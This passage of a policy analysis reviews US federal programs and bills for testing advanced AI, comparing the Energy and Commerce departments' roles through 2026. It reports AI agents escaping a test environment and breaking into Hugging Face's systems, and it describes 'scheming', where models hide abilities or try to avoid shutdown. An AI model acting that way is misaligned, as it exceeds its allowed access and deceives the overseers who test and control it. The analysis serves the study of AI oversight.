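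Oak Ridge has a tool called Photon that might fit the department's list, though GovCIO doesn't connect the two. GovCIO's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes how the laboratory's AI security researchers were preparing to release Photon to evaluate large numbers of models. It is meant to find vulnerabilities in models before agencies rely on them, for instance to protect infrastructure. Begoli, one of the researchers, said that people take months to assess a model, while an agency may need to deploy it within a month. Stevens had made the same argument for automated testing in 2023.

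Public programs clearly support the list's items on testbeds and the grid, and the NNSA's earlier work with Anthropic supports the one on CBRN threats. The department and the National Science Foundation set up a research network for privacy-enhancing technologies. The public can't see the scale of most of this work, or whether the CBRN testing has grown or shrunk since 2024.

### Resemblance and descent

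Genesis has much in common with FASST but may not be a renamed version of it. The same laboratories are building the same kinds of supercomputers, datasets and scientific models, and the department reused FASST's web address. But the laboratories had been proposing this work since before FASST had a name, and two administrations could have drawn on the same proposals separately. The department credits Trump's orders for the Genesis challenges, and neither section 50404 nor the Genesis order mentions FASST.

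The evidence that the testing programs descend from FASST is even weaker. The NNSA was testing models before FASST existed, and the department connects Mjölnir with Genesis. A budget document that moved FASST's staff or money into one of these programs would be good evidence of descent, but FASST never received an appropriation. The old web address shows only that the department replaced FASST's material with newer material.

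The table lists FASST's safety elements, from both the department's plans and the Senate bill, and the status of each in late 2026. "Continued" means that similar work exists, whether or not it came from FASST.

| Element in the FASST texts | Position in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large scientific models | Continued | Section 50404 and the Genesis order both require work on them |
| "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" as a named pillar | Absent | The Genesis pillars are infrastructure, data, models and partnerships |
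| Testing models for CBRN misuse | Continued, by the department's account | The work began before FASST; its present scale is not public |
| Testing models for threats to the grid | Continued, with new testbeds | Mjölnir and Stormbreaker opened in 2026 |
| AI testbeds in general | Continued | The department described them at seven laboratories in 2025 |
| Research on reliability and trustworthiness | Changed | It appears within applied challenges and in tools such as Photon |
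| Research on alignment, deception and autonomous action | Not established | The law, the order and the challenge titles don't mention it |
| AI risk program and its taxonomy | Absent | The duty lapsed with S. 4664, and neither Genesis text replaces it |
| Classified data platforms for safety research | Not established | Classified testbeds exist, but their use for this purpose is unclear |
| AI to counter nuclear and other threats | Continued | Three of the 26 challenges concern nuclear threats |
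| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Continued, by the department's account | The department lists them at the old FASST address |
| Responsible release of open models | Changed | The department plans open-weight models but has published no threshold for misuse |
| Annual report to Congress on AI risks | Absent | The order requires a report to the president on the program's progress |

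## Later proposals for federal testing of advanced AI

On 29 September 2025, two months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill proposed a much stronger testing role for the Energy Department than FASST would have created. Companies could not release an advanced model unless they took part in the department's testing, which S. 4664 would have made voluntary.

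In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley says testing would keep Congress and the public better informed about the risks, and Blumenthal accuses companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Neither senator explains in his statement why the testers should work at the Energy Department.

### What S. 2938 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1. Lockwood estimates that this would have occupied the entire Frontier supercomputer for at least three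 to six months. At that rate, training a model at the threshold would have taken at least eight to sixteen months.

A threshold based on the computing used in training is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but it goes out of date. Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, while ordinary models rise above it as chips get cheaper. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

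Developers above the threshold would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary the materials needed for it, which could include code, training data and weights. A company would count as a developer, and so have these duties, once it took steps to begin training such a system. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Deployment would include publishing an open model and selling access to a closed one, but not using a model inside the company that made it.

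The penalty for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A leading AI developer might be able to afford the minimum, which comes to $365 million a year. The rules have no starting date of their own, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. Read literally, the bill would bar even a cooperative company from releasing a covered model in that period, though Congress could fix this with one sentence.

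Testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss of control, a risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving people, for instance by hiding abilities or trying to avoid being shut down. It also includes serious harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. The effect on jobs is harder to test than scheming, which a red team can look for in a laboratory, because it depends on how millions of employers use a model. The definition of loss of control is too broad to be much use as written, because it covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

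Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan, based on the test results, for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. The bill has two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee. It will expire with the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, which is very unlikely.

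### Compared with the 2024 program

| | AI risk program in S. 4664 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody; the Secretary seeks partnerships | Every developer of a system above the computing threshold |
| What the department tests | AI systems of any size, for at least seven risks (nine in the committee's version) | Systems above the threshold, for "adverse AI incidents" |
| What happens after a bad result | The Secretary must mitigate the risk, by means the bill leaves open | The developer gets a report, and the Secretary recommends ways to contain or reduce the risk |
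| Who sees the results | Congress, through an annual report | The developer and Congress |
| Who pays | July text: $2.4 billion a year for all of FASST; committee's version: no amount | No new money and no fee for developers |

A developer complies with the deployment ban by taking part in the testing and supplying what the Secretary requests. The model doesn't have to pass, and the Secretary can't block one that did badly. A company that met these conditions could release its model the day after the testers reported that it helps people build weapons. The Secretary might argue that taking part means waiting for the tests to finish, but the bill has no explicit requirement to wait and no deadline for the tests.

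Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also notes that the bill would not let the department regulate developers. But the review calls the duty to provide information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly grow into active regulation. That is plausible because the program's main product is advice on how to regulate, although Congress would have to pass another law first.

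S. 2938 does more than S. 4664 to make testing impartial. It calls, "to the extent feasible", for outside assessments and for blind evaluations, in which testers presumably wouldn't know whose model they were testing. The bill probably wouldn't cover models the department built itself, because its duties fall on a "person" who develops a system for commerce, and courts don't normally read "person" to include the federal government. The department could therefore still be the only evaluator of its own models.

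The bill also makes classified testing the standard method, even in tests for scheming, where secrecy is least useful. Developers would at least receive a formal report, which S. 4664 did not require. Neither bill would give the public a right to any results.

The lack of money is a bigger problem here than in the committee's version of S. 4664 because testing is compulsory. A voluntary program would do little without funding, but companies required to undergo testing could be left waiting if there is no money to hire testers.

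Both S. 2938 and the 2024 bill, S. 4664, would have the Secretary of Energy evaluate AI for deception, threats to infrastructure and resistance to human control. Hawley could have borrowed from S. 4664, since he sat on the Senate energy committee when it approved the bill. But S. 2938 doesn't mention S. 4664 or FASST, and it uses terms that aren't in the earlier bill, such as scheming, jailbreaking and superintelligence. Its compulsory parts are at least as likely to come from Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2023 proposal that an independent body license advanced AI.

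### Whether testing should be compulsory

The main argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary testing misses the companies that most need it. Testing delays the careful developers that volunteer, while careless competitors skip it and release their models first. The government can also lose access to a model for unrelated reasons, as nearly happened with Claude in February 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the large AI companies can similarly limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

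One advantage of voluntary testing is candour, since engineers may answer a compulsory request with only what the law requires. The NNSA and Anthropic built their nuclear classifier by exchanging drafts and results, a kind of cooperation that is hard to compel.

Requiring developers to take part would also create a security problem. The Secretary could ask for the weights of every leading American model, and a spy who got into the department's systems could then steal them all at once. S. 2938 has no provision for protecting the material developers hand over. Testers could reduce the danger by examining models on the developers' own computers, but the bill doesn't require this.

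A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, avoids some of these difficulties. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the bill, by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the national laboratories test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks. It would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over five years. They would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protections for trade secrets. The program's name and seven-year life closely resemble those in S. 2938.

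The ATOMIC Act makes better use of the Energy Department, since nuclear weapons are the subject on which other testers are least able to replace it. The bill also covers deceptive behaviour and unpredictability in high-stakes settings, and the department has less of an advantage in testing for these. But the nuclear focus would make it easier to decide which experts to hire and which results to keep secret.

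### The case for the Commerce Department

Many other proposals would give the leading role to the Commerce Department. Its US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

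The Commerce Department already tests advanced AI, and it has no frontier models of its own to promote. Its testing centre is part of NIST, which mainly works on measurement and standards. For the few tests that need security clearances, Commerce can borrow the Energy Department's experts, as it planned to do through the TRAINS Taskforce. Lending a few weapons scientists to a general testing body is easier than making a weapons and science agency responsible for testing AI's effects on civil liberties.

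Recent work supports part of this case. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train for the test. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for judging the risk of AI models in chemistry. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes it as a tool for government agencies. Chemical weapons were one of the threats on the Energy Department's list, but this benchmark came from a partnership with Commerce.

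The centre's own condition is a problem. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead officials to change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

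Moving the testers to the Energy Department would fix only some of these serious weaknesses. The department's laboratories have more scientists and steadier budgets, but the Secretary of Energy also works for the president, so the White House could pressure testers there too. Congress could better protect testers in either place by legally requiring them to publish what they safely can.

The "Great American AI Act", a House discussion draft from June 2026, would write the Commerce centre into law and authorize $100 million a year for it. The Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would also run a joint testbed program, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that large developers would have to submit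 to audits by independent organisations under Commerce's supervision. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would divide the work similarly. Commerce's centre would develop voluntary standards, while shared testbeds would draw on the Energy Department's laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

### Who tests what under current policy

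The Trump administration's policy began with roughly the same division of work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 put Commerce's centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have CBRN and cyber expertise. The plan also called for the Energy Department to invest in testbeds, which gave it a useful role in testing but not the lead.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 assigned the most sensitive cyber testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rather than to either department. It told them to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Models that cross a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers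 for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval in advance.

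Under the order, the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, which is a version of the builder-as-judge problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. All but one of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal status, but the paper's four examples, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already hold Defense Department contracts.

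The Energy Department still tests AI in its own field. Sandia's STAISYS project evaluates AI in simulated critical energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The departments also cooperate on applied AI, but not through a joint program for testing commercial models. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August, with two efforts run by its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

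### After the breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Other developers disclosed similar incidents in the following months. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938.

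The bill's deployment ban would not have applied to a model that its developer was testing internally. Compulsory evaluation might have revealed earlier that the agents would leave their test environment, but a government tester could have caused the same accident by running them on a badly isolated network. The Energy Department's closed networks can therefore help by containing dangerous agents as well as keeping spies out, a benefit that FASST's supporters seldom mentioned. But an agent may behave differently when it can't reach the real internet.

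Most of the new proposals still favoured departments other than Energy. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test their products. They also considered a role for the courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

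A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have private evaluators, registered with Commerce, assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Commerce could ask a court to block a model, but only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The disaster would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft too weak and that Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds. Unlike S. 2938, though, the draft includes a way to stop a dangerous model.

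The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, a team to oversee them, an external auditor and an independent committee to review the findings. These four measures don't include testing by the Energy Department or any other agency. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

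In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the Office of Personnel Management and the Federal Trade Commission. Later that month CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, including limits on the agents' network access. The Energy Department, which has long experience containing dangerous work, was not one of the publishers.

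By the start of December 2026, neither the breaches nor the accord had visibly changed the department's role in testing, and no new bill to change it had become law. The Force's report on AI risks is due around the start of February 2027 and could recommend a change. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, after an election in which many voters cared about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, her AI regulation bill, to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.
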